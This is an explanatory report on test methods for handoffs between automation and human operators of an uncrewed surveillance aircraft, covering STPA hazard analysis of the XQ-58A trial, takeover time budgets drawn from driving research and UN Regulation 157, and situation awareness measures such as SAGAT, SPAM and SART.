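The analysts also have to state when each command is unsafe. Wijayratne (2024) describes a flight-test team that kept leaving the timing context out of its analysis. The team first classed a pilot's control input as unsafe if it came before an automatic fault-insertion program had finished, then realised that it wanted the pilot to intervene if the program itself had a fault. Similarly, an operator who takes control before the surveillance aircraft requests a handover could be interrupting a safe recovery or correcting a drift that the aircraft has not detected. A test should give opposite results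 for these two cases.

*Safe Transitions Between a Driver and an Automated Driving System* identifies three risks to check the list against: an unfair transition, mode confusion and becoming stuck in transition. The last is easy to miss in the table because each message may be correct even though the exchange never finishes. A test team could interrupt the exchange after the request and again after the operator's confirmation, then see whether the aircraft and operator can recover. The paper also shows that safety requirements depend on whether engineers assume one, two or more driver failures. A trial might therefore include an operator who misses the first alert and then presses the wrong button.

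### How one flight-test team used STPA

Ryan Bowers, a US Air Force flight test engineer, and John Thomas of MIT used STPA to analyse an XQ-58A, a large uncrewed aircraft. In July 2023 the Air Force flew it under the control of neural networks trained by trial and reward in simulation. The aircraft and the AI came from separate programmes. During a single flight, control could pass among a remote pilot, a conventional autopilot and the AI.

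Bowers and Thomas presented the original study in October 2023, and MIT AeroAstro's *"Safety implications of autonomous vehicles" wins Best Paper at 2023 Symposium* reproduces its abstract. After completing the usual airworthiness and safety reviews, the team held three STPA sessions before the flight: four days on the aircraft alone, five on the aircraft with the AI, and two on the AI in more detail. The first two sessions included training in the method.

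The team treated the AI as a black box that could do anything at any time, and analysed whether the protections around it were adequate. These included limits on the AI's commands and automatic trips that disabled it if the aircraft exceeded its speed or altitude limits. The remote pilot could also disable it manually. The control diagram also included the remote pilot, the autonomy operator, the test conductor, and a pilot observing from a nearby aircraft.

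The analysis found a handoff problem on the remote pilot's display. An indicator showed whether "autonomy mode" was on, but the mode could be on while the AI was not flying the aircraft, and the pilot had no direct indication of what the AI was doing. According to MIT AeroAstro, the original handoff design could lead to potentially catastrophic confusion over whether the pilot or the AI was in control. Bowers and Thomas recommended an unambiguous indicator of the AI's status. A team could test such an indicator by switching between the AI and the ordinary autopilot without warning and asking the pilot which is flying.

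The manoeuvre meant to make the handoff safe was a second problem. The aircraft would level its wings and nose, stabilise at its current speed and then give control to the remote pilot. The study found that this introduced unforeseen risks. One plausible example is that the aircraft levels out towards another aircraft its automation has not taken into account. A useful test would start the manoeuvre from steep turns, dives and positions close to other traffic, first in simulation.

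Two of the automatic protections were also weaker than they appeared. The command limits kept each command within bounds but could not stop dangerous combinations of commands, or a series that made the aircraft swing further each time. The speed and altitude limits that disabled the AI were hard to change, so the team could test that mechanism only by flying the aircraft to the real limits. With adjustable limits, the team could have triggered the handoff at a safe speed and altitude.

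DoD reports that the work found 50 additional safety-critical issues and led to 49 changes to the flight-test procedures. The earlier reviews had apparently missed a good deal, but it is unclear how much of the improvement came from STPA itself, since another team given 11 days might have found some of the issues using a different method. Bowers and Thomas also described procedures as a heavy-handed way to deal with some of the problems. The design was already fixed, so they recommended using STPA earlier, while engineers can still change the controls and displays.

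They recommend setting aside at least five days for a detailed analysis and doing it in person with the test team, operators, people who know the system well and, if possible, STPA experts.

### The limits of STPA

STPA does not directly estimate how likely an accident is or how severe it would be. It can show that an operator might receive a request too late, but not whether that would happen once in ten flights or once in a million. A team can add a risk assessment afterwards, but will need other evidence for the probabilities.

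DoD also warns that the quality of the results can vary widely with how well the analysts know STPA and the system. Wijayratne's team had flight-test experience but still struggled with timing, and it describes a workshop with Thomas as its breakthrough. A long list of hazards could therefore mean that the design is dangerous, that the team was thorough, or that the team split the same problem into many entries.

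*Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety* (Thomas and Van Houdt, 2024) also supports the use of STPA. It reports on a project for the US Federal Aviation Administration in which specialists from aviation authorities and NASA applied STPA to real systems that had already been through standard safety assessments. They found flaws that independent teams using existing methods had overlooked. The organisers then compared the results with problems that had occurred in service, which they had withheld from the participants. This is stronger evidence than an exercise in which analysts already know about the accident. But Thomas helped develop STPA and co-wrote both this evaluation and the XQ-58A study, so neither is independent.

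Two teams can check for missed hazards by analysing the same handoff separately. Suppose one team finds 40 hazards and the other finds 30, with 20 in common, so together they have found 50. If the teams worked independently and every hazard was equally easy to find, the estimated total would be 40 × 30 ÷ 20, or 60, so about ten would remain undiscovered. In practice, both teams are likely to miss the most obscure hazards, which would make the estimate too low. A reviewer therefore has reason not to treat the 50 as a complete list.

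### Following failures and searching for boundaries

Failure path testing examines a sequence of events that could end in a loss. In 2009, Air France 447 crashed after ice blocked its airspeed sensors and the autopilot disconnected, which shows why the sequence matters as well as the original fault. For the surveillance aircraft, one path might begin with jamming that delays the handoff request, so that the operator's confirmation arrives just as the aircraft starts its fallback. Software that handles each event correctly on its own may still fail when the two happen almost together.

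Testers can create such paths by feeding the system invalid data, slowing the network, using up its memory or crashing one of its programs. DoD recommends also checking what happens after the error, including what alert the user receives and whether the system recovers or continues safely with fewer functions. A handoff test should also check whether the operator can act on the alert. For example, an operator could not tell from an accurate alert such as "Navigation error 17" that the map should be ignored.

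Once testers have automated the test for a failure path, they can rerun it after every software update. This catches faults that return, but no team can list every possible path in a complex system. DoD also notes that these tests can produce false alarms or miss failures that do not show up immediately.

Boundary search looks for the conditions in which a small change turns success into failure. Suppose an aircraft is flying at 60 metres per second straight towards forbidden airspace when jamming begins. Detection and communication take 10 seconds, a simulated operator takes another 20, and the aircraft needs 600 metres to turn. It travels 30 × 60 = 1,800 metres before the turn starts, so it needs 2,400 metres in total to avoid the airspace.

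In this simple case, arithmetic gives the boundary. A search program without that answer could start with one safe run at 4 kilometres and one failed run at 1 kilometre, then keep testing the midpoint between the closest safe and failed runs. The run at 2.5 kilometres succeeds, those at 1.75, 2.13 and 2.31 kilometres fail, and the one at 2.41 kilometres succeeds. These seven runs narrow the boundary to between 2.31 and 2.41 kilometres. Testing every 100 metres from 1 to 4 kilometres would have taken 31 runs.

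An automated search saves more test runs when several conditions vary together. Ten values for each of six conditions would produce a million combinations. In Costello's study of degraded sensors, six kinds of sensor error produced 729 combinations, which is what three values for each would give. The search can use early results to choose later runs, concentrating on where the outcome changes sharply. DoD also suggests looking for outliers, which are results far from the usual pattern, because they may reveal an unusual failure elsewhere.

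The search results depend on the simulation's accuracy, and for handoffs the simulated operator is usually the least accurate part. If the program assumes that every operator responds in 20 seconds, it will find a boundary that looks precise but does not hold for real operators, whose response times vary. The team can repeat the search with faster and slower simulated operators, then test real people on cases near the resulting boundaries. It should also test some cases well inside the supposedly safe region, in case the boundary is wrong.

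### Ranking the cases

These methods can easily produce more cases than a programme can test with real operators. One way to rank the cases is by Risk Priority Number. VTT, a Finnish research organisation, proposes this number in its guide to STPA for identifying the most critical results. Analysts usually score a failure from 1 to 10 for each of severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, then multiply the three scores. The values below for the surveillance aircraft are invented.

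| Case | Severity | Likelihood | Difficulty of detection | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfeit signals cause drift without a handoff request | 9 | 3 | 9 | 243 |
| Jamming delays the request | 9 | 5 | 4 | 180 |
| The aircraft makes needless requests in rough air | 4 | 9 | 3 | 108 |
| The autopilot releases control before confirmation | 9 | 2 | 5 | 90 |

The method ranks counterfeit signals first, which is reasonable because both the aircraft and the operator may miss them. But it also ranks needless requests above a release that could leave nobody flying the aircraft. The scores are judgements, and a severity of 8 is not necessarily twice as bad as a severity of 4, so multiplying them can make the ranking look more precise than it is. The likelihood scores are especially uncertain for a new system with little flight history.

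A safer approach is to put every case that could cause an unacceptable loss in the first group, whatever its likelihood score. Within that group, the team can prioritize cases that leave the operator little time, give no warning or involve an untested protection. Needless handoff requests would come later, unless repeated false alarms made operators likely to ignore a real one. A case might also move up if a quick bench test could settle it. If the team leaves out a serious case, it should name the case in the test plan, explain the decision and state what other evidence covers the risk.

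## Setting the time an operator has to take over

Each handoff on the test list needs a deadline before testers can pass or fail it. The deadline depends on how soon the loss would happen, not on how quickly people usually respond. The operator gets only the time that the aircraft and the data link have not already used.

### Working back from the loss

In an invented case, the surveillance aircraft will enter forbidden airspace 30 seconds after a navigation fault begins unless someone turns it away. The aircraft takes 4 seconds to detect the fault, the alert takes 2 seconds to reach the operator's station, and the turn takes 6 seconds. The operator must therefore act by 24 seconds after the fault. The alert arrives at 6 seconds, which leaves a time budget of 18 seconds:

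30 − 4 − 2 − 6 = 18

A first version of the requirement might be that at least 95 per cent of operators shall take effective action within 18 seconds of the alert reaching the station. To check this, the test team needs the whole spread of takeover times, which is usually lopsided because nobody can respond in less than zero seconds but a distracted operator may take half a minute. A lognormal distribution, in which the logarithms of the times follow a bell curve, has this shape.

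Suppose that takeover times in this case are lognormal with a median of 8 seconds, and that their logarithms have a standard deviation of 0.6. About two-thirds of takeovers then fall between 4.4 and 14.6 seconds. On the logarithmic scale, the 18-second deadline is ln(18/8) / 0.6, or 1.35, standard deviations above the mean, so about 91 per cent of takeovers meet it. Ninety-five per cent of operators take over within 8 × e^(1.645 × 0.6), or about 21.5, seconds.

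The median operator has 10 seconds to spare, but the design misses the 95 per cent requirement by 3.5 seconds. A test report that gave only the median, or the mean of 9.6 seconds, would make the design look adequate even though about one handoff in eleven would come too late.

The other terms in the sum vary as well. If detection took 1 second in half the runs and 7 seconds in the rest, it would still average 4 seconds, but the budget would be 21 seconds in the fast-detection runs and 15 in the slow ones. The success rate would fall to about 90 per cent overall and 85 per cent in the slow-detection runs. The team should therefore calculate the budget separately for difficult conditions, such as weak jamming that takes longer to detect or a tailwind that widens the turn.

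The lognormal curve is also an assumption. It does not account for an operator who has left the station and never responds, so the team should count every missing response as a failure. The team also needs enough trials to estimate the slow end of the curve, which takes far more data than estimating the median.

### What earlier detection would change

The table keeps the same operators and changes only the delays before the alert arrives.

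| Design | Time budget | Operators who act in time |
|---|---|---|
| Detection takes 10 seconds | 12 seconds | 75% |
| Detection takes 4 seconds, as in the original case | 18 seconds | 91% |
| Detection takes 2 seconds | 20 seconds | 94% |
| Detection takes half a second | 21.5 seconds | 95% |
| Detection and delivery are both instant | 24 seconds | 97% |

Engineers would have to cut detection time from 4 seconds to half a second to meet the 95 per cent requirement through faster detection alone. Even instant detection would not meet a 99 per cent requirement, because the slowest operators in that group take about 32 seconds, longer than the whole sequence from fault to loss. The programme would have to make another change, such as starting the turn automatically or keeping the aircraft farther from the boundary.

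Helping the slowest operators could work as well as improving the detector. If better training or a clearer display reduced the standard deviation of the logarithms of response times from 0.6 to 0.49, 95 per cent of operators would act within 18 seconds, even with the median still at 8 seconds.

Operators may also take longer to respond when they have more time. *Predicting Driver Takeover Time in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2021) cites meta-analyses in which each extra second of warning lengthened drivers' takeover time by 0.2 to 0.3 seconds. If the same held here, cutting detection time by 2 seconds would raise the median takeover time from 8 to about 8.5 seconds, and about 92 per cent of operators would act in time instead of the 94 per cent in the table. The team should therefore repeat the operator trial after improving the detector.

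Some aircraft could warn the pilot before the automation reaches its limit. Eraslan, Yildiz and Annaswamy (2020) point out in *Shared Control Between Pilots and Autopilots* that autopilots which disengage when they become ineffective may bring the pilot back at the worst possible time. They propose monitoring how much control capacity remains. If a control surface can move 20 degrees and the autopilot is already using 15, a quarter of its capacity is left. An alert at that point would give the pilot more time to take over than an alert at 20 degrees.

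In simulations, arrangements based on this measure kept the aircraft closer to its intended path and left more control capacity in reserve. The participants were an airline pilot and several university students, so the result is better evidence for the idea than for any particular alert threshold. The method would also do little against counterfeit satellite signals, which can pull an aircraft off course without straining its controls.

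### How long drivers take

The 8-second median is invented, and a real programme has to measure its own. Driving research, mostly in simulators, offers a starting point.

*Take over!* (Gold, Damböck and colleagues, 2013) tested 32 BMW employees in a moving simulator of a car that drove itself along a motorway at 120 km/h. The researchers told them the system was flawless and gave them a visual task on a tablet or a fixed screen. After about 14 minutes, the vehicle ahead changed lanes and revealed a crash. At that moment, a tone and an icon signalled the driver to take over, 5 or 7 seconds before the car would have hit it. Each driver faced the crash only once, so nobody could learn from an earlier attempt.

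| Average time after the request | 5 seconds of warning | 7 seconds of warning |
|---|---|---|
| First deliberate braking | 2.06 seconds | 3.10 seconds |
| First deliberate steering | 2.27 seconds | 3.65 seconds |

Drivers with 2 more seconds of warning braked about 1 second later and steered about 1.4 seconds later, but still had more time left for the manoeuvre. The analysis covered 28 of the 32 drivers, because the other four noticed the crash scene early, which changed their reactions.

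Drivers take much longer to resume control when there is no emergency. In *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked 26 drivers in a simulator to take over with no emergency ahead, while either monitoring the system or reading a newspaper. Those reading were slower, and their times varied more. Eureka Magazine's *Takeover time in driverless cars crucial to safety* gives the full range as 1.9 to 25.7 seconds. A later paper by Eriksson, Petermeijer and colleagues, *Rolling out the red (and green) carpet*, reports that the median takeover time was 2.1 to 3.5 seconds longer without time pressure than with it, depending on what the driver was doing. It also repeats the argument that designing for the average driver excludes a large part of the driving population, because some drivers take far longer than average.

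*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) is the largest collection of results, pooling 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The studies reported 520 average takeover times, one for each experimental condition, ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds with an overall average of 2.72 seconds. The slowest average came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown, so it mostly reflects how long they chose to take.

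The figures of 2.72 and 19.79 seconds are both averages of groups, so they don't give the expected time for an individual operator or the longest time anyone could need. A group averaging 3 seconds can include someone who took 10. Zhang and colleagues note that accidents may result from extreme times, such as that of a driver who has fallen asleep. Some studies also left out drivers who never reacted, which makes their averages too short. Zhang and colleagues state that their results cannot support a general rule about how much time is safe.

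Zhang and colleagues found that conditions with longer average times also had a wider spread, with a correlation of 0.82. This is consistent with a lognormal distribution, in which anything that doubles the median also doubles the 95th percentile. They also found that a lognormal curve fitted the group averages better than a normal one, but this does not show that individual operators' times are lognormal.

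Newer work has not replaced these figures. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a systematic review, gives the same range and overall average as the 2019 paper, so it should not count as independent confirmation. It adds that times can differ substantially between real cars and simulators. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) cites a review that found most reporting still relied on averages, so an evaluator who wants to know about the slowest 5 per cent will often need the raw data.

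### What makes a takeover slower

Zhang and colleagues also compared pairs of conditions within the same experiment. These comparisons are better evidence of cause than differences between experiments, because the participants, simulator and instructions are usually alike.

| Comparison | Average change in takeover time |
|---|---|
| A long time budget instead of a short one | 1.35 seconds slower |
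| Holding a device instead of having free hands | 1.33 seconds slower |
| A hands-free visual task instead of no task | 0.29 seconds slower |
| A sound or vibration instead of a visual alert alone | 1.41 seconds faster |
| A second takeover instead of the first | 1.00 second faster |
| A request the driver could anticipate | 0.54 seconds faster |

The figures for alert type and anticipation each rest on five or fewer studies. Even the better-supported figures change with the method used to estimate them. When Zhang and colleagues fitted a statistical model to all 520 averages, holding a device added about 0.6 seconds to a typical urgent takeover, less than half the effect in the direct comparisons. Gold and colleagues found no significant difference between the tablet and the fixed screen, though their groups were small.

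Other tasks appear to delay takeover most when they occupy the operator's eyes or hands. According to *Predicting Driver Takeover Time in Conditionally Automated Driving*, drivers with a listening task took over about as quickly as those with no task. This suggests that typing a report would delay a drone operator more than listening to the radio. But a radio message about a second emergency could still delay the operator's decision, even if their hands were free.

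Drivers with plenty of time may check their mirrors or adjust their seat before taking control, so a slow response does not always mean they were unable to respond faster. Zhang and colleagues distinguish the ability to respond from the motivation to do so. In the invented case, an alert that gives no deadline may lead an operator who has 18 seconds to act as if they had a minute. Adding a countdown could shorten the slowest responses, but it might also encourage people to act before they understand the problem. A trial could compare alerts with and without a countdown.

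Explanations can cause a delay too. *The Design of Informative Take-Over Requests for Semi-Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems* (2024), on alerts for a drone controller, cites a driving study in which people grabbed the wheel later when an explanation came with the request. The task did not require them to understand the situation, so the study could measure the delay but not much of the explanation's benefit. In another driving experiment, people braked faster when they heard a sound 20 seconds before the request. An aircraft could give such a warning when its satellite signal is weakening gradually, but not when a sudden fault leaves only 30 seconds before the loss.

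Practice during a trial can make operators look faster than they would be in service. If repeated attempts reduced the median from 8 to 7 seconds, the share of operators acting in time would rise from 91 to 94 per cent with no change to the aircraft. An operator in service may not have handled a real handoff for months, and would probably respond more slowly than in the trial, given Bainbridge's point about fading skills. The team should therefore report first attempts separately and record how long ago each operator last practised.

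### The ten seconds in UN Regulation 157

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which covers automated lane-keeping systems, sets the best-known fixed takeover time in road vehicle rules. These systems steer and control the speed of a car on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate opposing traffic. Amendments in force since January 2023 allow them to operate at up to 130 km/h. When the system needs the driver to take over, it issues a transition demand. If the driver does not respond, the system must wait at least 10 seconds before starting its fallback, which normally brings the car to a stop.

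Ten seconds is therefore the shortest time the car must normally wait for the driver before starting the fallback, though it can start the fallback immediately after a severe failure. The system keeps driving while it waits and must make the demand more insistent within 4 seconds. If a collision becomes imminent, the car must brake or swerve by itself. The 10-second minimum does not establish that every driver can take over in that time, and the car does not crash when the time runs out.

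For an event known in advance, such as a motorway exit, the car must issue the demand early enough to stop before the event if the driver never responds. At 130 km/h, a car travels about 360 metres in 10 seconds. Braking steadily at 4 metres per second squared, the normal upper limit for the fallback, takes another 9 seconds and about 160 metres. A car that kept its speed until the fallback began would therefore have to issue the demand at least 520 metres and 19 seconds ahead.

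The system must also keep checking that the driver is available, using at least two signs such as blinking or head movement. If it cannot confirm this, it warns the driver, and it must issue a transition demand if the warning lasts 15 seconds. Films and other entertainment on the car's own displays must stop when a demand begins. These measures should prevent some of the slowest responses. A drone programme that adopted the 10-second figure without monitoring its operators or providing a reliable fallback would lack much of what makes the figure workable.

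Researchers have proposed fixed limits. Zhang and colleagues describe one review that considered less than 7 seconds too short for a fully distracted driver, and another that judged 10 seconds adequate but warned that the driver's state and the situation also mattered. Any universal limit can be too strict in some cases and too lenient in others. In the invented aircraft case, a 10-second limit would fail about 35 per cent of operators, most of whom would have turned the aircraft in time. If the hazard were only 6 seconds away, the same limit would pass operators who acted too late.

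A fixed time limit still has advantages, since manufacturers know what to build and inspectors can check it with a clock. *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025) belongs to research on limits that adjust, which are harder to inspect. For a military test, a reasonable compromise is to derive a limit for each hazard and fix it in the test plan before the trial.

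### From drivers to drone operators

Some driving results should hold for military operators, because both groups have to notice an alert, leave another task, decide what to do and move their hands to the controls. A sound should reach someone looking at a second screen more reliably than an icon, in a car or a ground station. Zhang and colleagues argue that simulator results may be right about the direction of an effect even when the number of seconds is wrong. A driving simulator also resembles a drone station in that both show the outside world on a screen.

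The number of seconds is much harder to carry over from driving. Many driving scenarios present a visible obstacle and a choice between braking and steering. The drone operator may have to work out that a plausible map is false, which could take far longer. Military operators are selected and trained, which should help, but they may also be six hours into a night shift, whereas the drivers in the experiment by Gold and colleagues had been travelling for about a quarter of an hour. An operator with several aircraft may also receive more than one takeover request at once. These driving experiments are not a useful comparison for a decision on whether to fire.

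The estimate for drone operators also depends on how an evaluator applies the driving figures. In Zhang and colleagues' model, holding a device makes an urgent takeover about 26 per cent slower. Increasing the invented 8-second median by 26 per cent gives 10.1 seconds and a success rate of 83 per cent. Adding the 1.33 seconds from Zhang and colleagues' direct comparisons instead gives 9.3 seconds and 86 per cent. The driving data cannot show which calculation, if either, is right for a drone operator. They are more useful for deciding what to vary in the trial than for predicting its result.

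Remote control adds a delay that a driver does not face. The original calculation included the 2 seconds the alert took to reach the operator, but not the time the operator's command took to reach the aircraft. If the command also takes 2 seconds, the operator has to act 2 seconds earlier, which reduces the time budget to 16 seconds and the success rate to 88 per cent.

The delay can also lengthen the recovery. An operator who steers by hand would see no response for 4 seconds, while the command travelled up and the picture came back, and might steer harder in that time, then have to correct the excess. If this stretched the recovery from 6 to 8 seconds, the budget would fall to 14 seconds and the success rate to 82 per cent. Sending a compass heading for the autopilot to follow should be less vulnerable to the delay, because the aircraft makes the fine corrections itself.

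A test team can measure the effect of link delay by giving comparable groups of operators the same fault over a simulated link with different added delays, for example 0, 0.5, 1 and 2 seconds. Clocks at the station and on the aircraft must agree so that the team can use the log to separate the operator's response time from the command's travel time. The team should then repeat some runs with a varying delay, since operators may learn to allow for a constant one.

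### When a fast response is a poor one

Gold and colleagues concluded that drivers with less warning reacted faster but generally worse. Three of the 15 drivers in the 5-second group stopped unnecessarily or swerved onto the hard shoulder. Few drivers in either group looked over their shoulder before changing lanes. The simulated middle lane was empty, so no driver hit a vehicle in the blind spot, but one could have on a busy road.

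The researchers also measured the peak acceleration during each manoeuvre, since a car close to the limit of its tyres' grip can become unstable. It averaged 6.8 metres per second squared with 5 seconds of warning and 5.7 with 7 seconds, a difference that could easily have been chance. The comparison with 13 other people who had been driving by hand is stronger. Their averages were only 2.9 and 1.8, so two extra seconds of warning did not make up for having been disengaged from the driving.

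A short takeover time can even signal danger, because people respond fastest when they are about to crash. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend publishing measures of takeover quality, such as peak acceleration and the smallest time to collision, which is how long it would take to hit an obstacle at the current closing speed. They also ask for data on each takeover. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* lists steering, braking and clearance from obstacles among the measures researchers use.

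For the surveillance aircraft, the team could record the following:

| Measure | Sign of a poor recovery |
|---|---|
| Direction of the first turn | The aircraft turns towards the boundary |
| Checks before the turn | The operator relies on the map without comparing it with the camera view |
| Smallest distance to the boundary and other aircraft | The margin falls below the planned minimum |
| Steepest bank and remaining control capacity | The aircraft comes close to its limits |
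| Changes of direction after the first turn | The operator repeatedly overcorrects |
| Time from effective action to a stable, safe course | The recovery takes longer than the 6 seconds allowed |

Takeover time does not end with a wrong turn, so an operator who turns towards the boundary after 5 seconds and reverses the turn after 14 has a takeover time of at least 14 seconds. A colleague who studies the camera view and turns correctly after 11 seconds has a shorter takeover time, despite first turning later.

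Even a correct first action can lead to a loss. Suppose an operator begins the correct turn 15 seconds after the alert, which is within the 18-second budget and 21 seconds after the fault. If the operator overcorrects and the recovery takes 10 seconds, the aircraft reaches a safe course 31 seconds after the fault, one second after crossing the boundary. A team that timed only the first action would record this as a pass.

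The requirement should set a limit for each measure that matters to safety and count a run as successful only if it meets every limit. Averaging these measures into one score could let a smooth turn make up for entering forbidden airspace. In this case, at least 95 per cent of runs would need an effective action within 18 seconds, a safe course within 6 seconds after that, and no breach of the boundary or of the minimum distance from other aircraft. The operator could still have turned the right way by luck, so the team also needs to find out what the operator understood at the time.

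## Measuring what the operator knows at takeover

A log can show that an operator turned the surveillance aircraft the right way after 11 seconds, but not whether the operator knew that the map was wrong. To find out, testers can question operators while a simulation is paused or while the task continues, have them rate their own understanding, track their eyes, or infer what they knew from their actions.

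Whichever method they use, testers first have to decide what the operator needs to know. Green, Armstrong and Mantua (2023), in *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing*, recommend a goal-directed task analysis. Testers interview experienced operators about their goals and decisions, then list the information each decision requires at Endsley's three levels: perception, comprehension and projection. For the surveillance aircraft, one goal is to stay out of forbidden airspace, and one decision is which way to turn. That decision requires the compass heading, the direction of drift and the time left before the aircraft reaches the boundary, but not the fuel level.

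### Stopping the simulation to ask

The Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), which Endsley introduced in 1988, works as follows:

1. Testers write questions from the task analysis and let operators practise answering them.
2. The operator flies a simulated mission, which freezes without warning while the displays go blank.
3. The operator answers questions at all three levels from memory.
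4. Testers compare the answers with the simulator's record of what was true at that moment, and the mission resumes.

*Measuring Situation Awareness* (2026), which combines 14 earlier reviews covering at least 477 studies, recommends leaving the first three minutes of a scenario undisturbed, then freezing it at least two or three times, at random, three to six minutes apart. Each freeze should last no more than two minutes and include about 10 to 15 questions.

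SAGAT cannot be used in live flight because it requires pausing the scenario. It also disturbs the handoff it measures. The pause gives the operator time to think, and a question about whether the map is reliable may reveal that it isn't. A takeover time recorded after a freeze is therefore poor evidence of how quickly the operator would normally take over, so the team should time takeovers in separate, uninterrupted runs. It should also freeze some runs during ordinary flight and leave some alerts without a freeze, or operators will learn to expect a freeze after every alert.

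### Asking while the mission continues

The Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM) leaves the simulation running and the displays visible. The operator gets a signal that a question is waiting, accepts it when ready, then hears the question and answers. Testers measure the time from the question to a correct answer. In theory, an operator who understands the situation either knows the answer or knows where to look for it.

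A question that waits for the operator to accept it competes with the task, and the operator can put it off until the pressure has passed. In a handoff with an 18-second budget, many operators would accept the question only after they had turned the aircraft, so their answers could no longer show what they knew before the turn. SPAM is more useful in the quiet period before the alert, for checking whether the operator is still following the flight. A live trial could use a version of SPAM in which a colleague asks the questions as ordinary radio calls, such as a request for the aircraft's heading, provided that a late answer would endanger nobody.

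### How well the two methods perform

The main comparison is Endsley (2021), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Direct Objective Measures of Situation Awareness*. One test was sensitivity, the percentage of studies in which a method detected a difference that theory predicted, for example between a good display and a bad one. *Measuring Situation Awareness* reports these results from it:

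| Result | SAGAT | SPAM |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 85.5% of 152 studies | 64% |
| Sensitivity when researchers followed the SAGAT procedure | 94% of 64 studies | Not applicable |
| Studies that found harm to performance or workload | 0 of 11 | 6 of 15 |

The results favour SAGAT, even though freezing a mission seems more disruptive. However, at least one study of construction work found SPAM less intrusive. The researchers Sarter and Woods also objected that the questions themselves may change what operators think about. The 11 SAGAT studies don't rule this out, because an operator could learn from the questions and still perform no worse after a freeze. Endsley invented SAGAT, although her review drew on studies by many other researchers.

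The review's other main finding, that both methods predict performance well, is weaker than it appears. Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification*, re-examined 38 of the review's papers. Endsley had given a paper the top score if at least one correlation between awareness and performance was statistically significant, and had averaged only the significant or nearly significant correlations.

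Papers that report several correlations can pass that test easily. If the true correlation is 0.29, as Bakdash and colleagues estimated, a single correlation measured with 24 participants has a 41 per cent chance of being significant. If a paper reports three independent correlations, the chance that at least one is significant is 1 − 0.59³, or about 79 per cent.

Endsley's filter removed 124 of the 241 correlations in those papers. The average correlation between awareness and performance was 0.46 with the filter and 0.29 without it. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in performance that is associated with awareness, which is about 21 per cent with the filter and 8 per cent without it.

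A larger analysis by Bakdash (2021) found that ten measures of awareness had an average correlation of 0.26 with task performance. It covered 678 results from 77 papers, and the plausible range for individual results was −0.15 to 0.60. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), which pools 87 studies, describes the link as moderate.

SAGAT remains the best-supported way to measure what an operator knows, but a good score is weak evidence that the operator will save the aircraft. A trial therefore has to measure both what the operator knows and whether they save the aircraft.

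### Six questions for a lost satellite signal

Suppose weak jamming has corrupted the surveillance aircraft's satellite position. The map still shows the aircraft on its planned route, but it has drifted right, towards forbidden airspace. The timing is the same as in the earlier example. The aircraft crosses the boundary 30 seconds after the fault, the alert takes 6 seconds to arrive and the turn needs another 6, so the operator has 18 seconds to act. The simulation freezes when the operator gives the first steering command, or at the end of the 18 seconds if there is none. The answers then show what the operator knew at that point.

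| Level | Question | Counts as correct |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | What is the aircraft's compass heading? | Within 10 degrees |
| Perception | Which source is the autopilot using for position: satellite, inertial sensors, camera or none? | The right choice |
| Comprehension | Which of these can you safely steer by: map position, compass, camera view? | All three judged correctly |
| Comprehension | Has the aircraft drifted left of its route, right of it, or not at all? | The right choice |
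| Projection | If nobody turns the aircraft, how many seconds will pass before it enters forbidden airspace? | Within 5 seconds |
| Projection | If the data link failed now, would the aircraft continue, loiter or turn for home? | The right choice |

Each correct answer earns one point, and the team reports the score for each level separately, because a good memory for headings should not make up for a wrong forecast. "Don't know" scores zero, but the team should record it separately from a wrong answer, since an operator who knows the position is uncertain may check it. The test plan should also name the questions an operator must get right, which here would be what to steer by and the time to the boundary.

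The team should mix these six questions with routine ones about fuel, the data link and other traffic, so that the operator can't infer the fault from the questions. It also has to check that the displays showed the answer to every question. If nothing on the screen indicated the drift, a wrong answer about it reflects a flaw in the display.

### A fast operator who cannot predict

Two invented operators face this scenario, and both turn the aircraft left, away from the boundary, within the 18 seconds.

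| Result | Operator A | Operator B |
|---|---|---|
| Time from alert to correct turn | 5 seconds | 11 seconds |
| Perception | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Comprehension | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Projection | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Operator's estimate of time to the boundary | 60 seconds | 15 seconds |
| True time to the boundary at the freeze | 19 seconds | 13 seconds |

On takeover time alone, operator A did better. But A had learned in training to turn left whenever the navigation alert sounds, and would have turned into the forbidden airspace if it had been on the left. A also believed a minute remained, and so might have turned too gently to clear the boundary. The team can check for a memorised response by putting the boundary on the left in some runs.

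Green and colleagues caution against assuming that an operator who performed well had good awareness. They point out that the link between awareness and performance is only probabilistic, so an operator can get good results despite poor understanding.

### Why confidence is not awareness

The Situational Awareness Rating Technique (SART) is a questionnaire that operators usually fill in after the mission. In its common ten-item form, they rate the demands on their attention, the attention they had available and their understanding, each item from 1 to 7. The overall score is understanding minus the difference between demand and supply:

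SART = understanding − (demand − supply)

On SART, an operator who scores 15 for understanding, 12 for demand and 20 for supply gets 15 − (12 − 20), or 23. If a more hectic handoff had raised demand to 18, the score would have fallen to 17, even though the operator understood just as much. For this reason, critics argue that SART largely measures workload.

SART is popular partly because it works in live trials and doesn't interrupt the mission. But *Measuring Situation Awareness* reports that most studies find no significant correlation between SART and the question-based methods. SART scores rise with operators' confidence, and people tend to rate their awareness higher after a success. In one study that asked people factual questions and how sure they were of their answers, SART scores rose with confidence but fell as accuracy increased.

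Operators' confidence is especially misleading when satellite signals are counterfeit, because nothing looks wrong. Suppose jamming blanks the map for 20 operators, 14 of whom can still say roughly where the aircraft is, and the group's average confidence is 60 per cent. Another 20 see a sharp but false position, and only 4 answer correctly, but their group's average confidence is 90 per cent. If the displays were judged by confidence, the second would rank higher, although far fewer of its users knew where the aircraft was.

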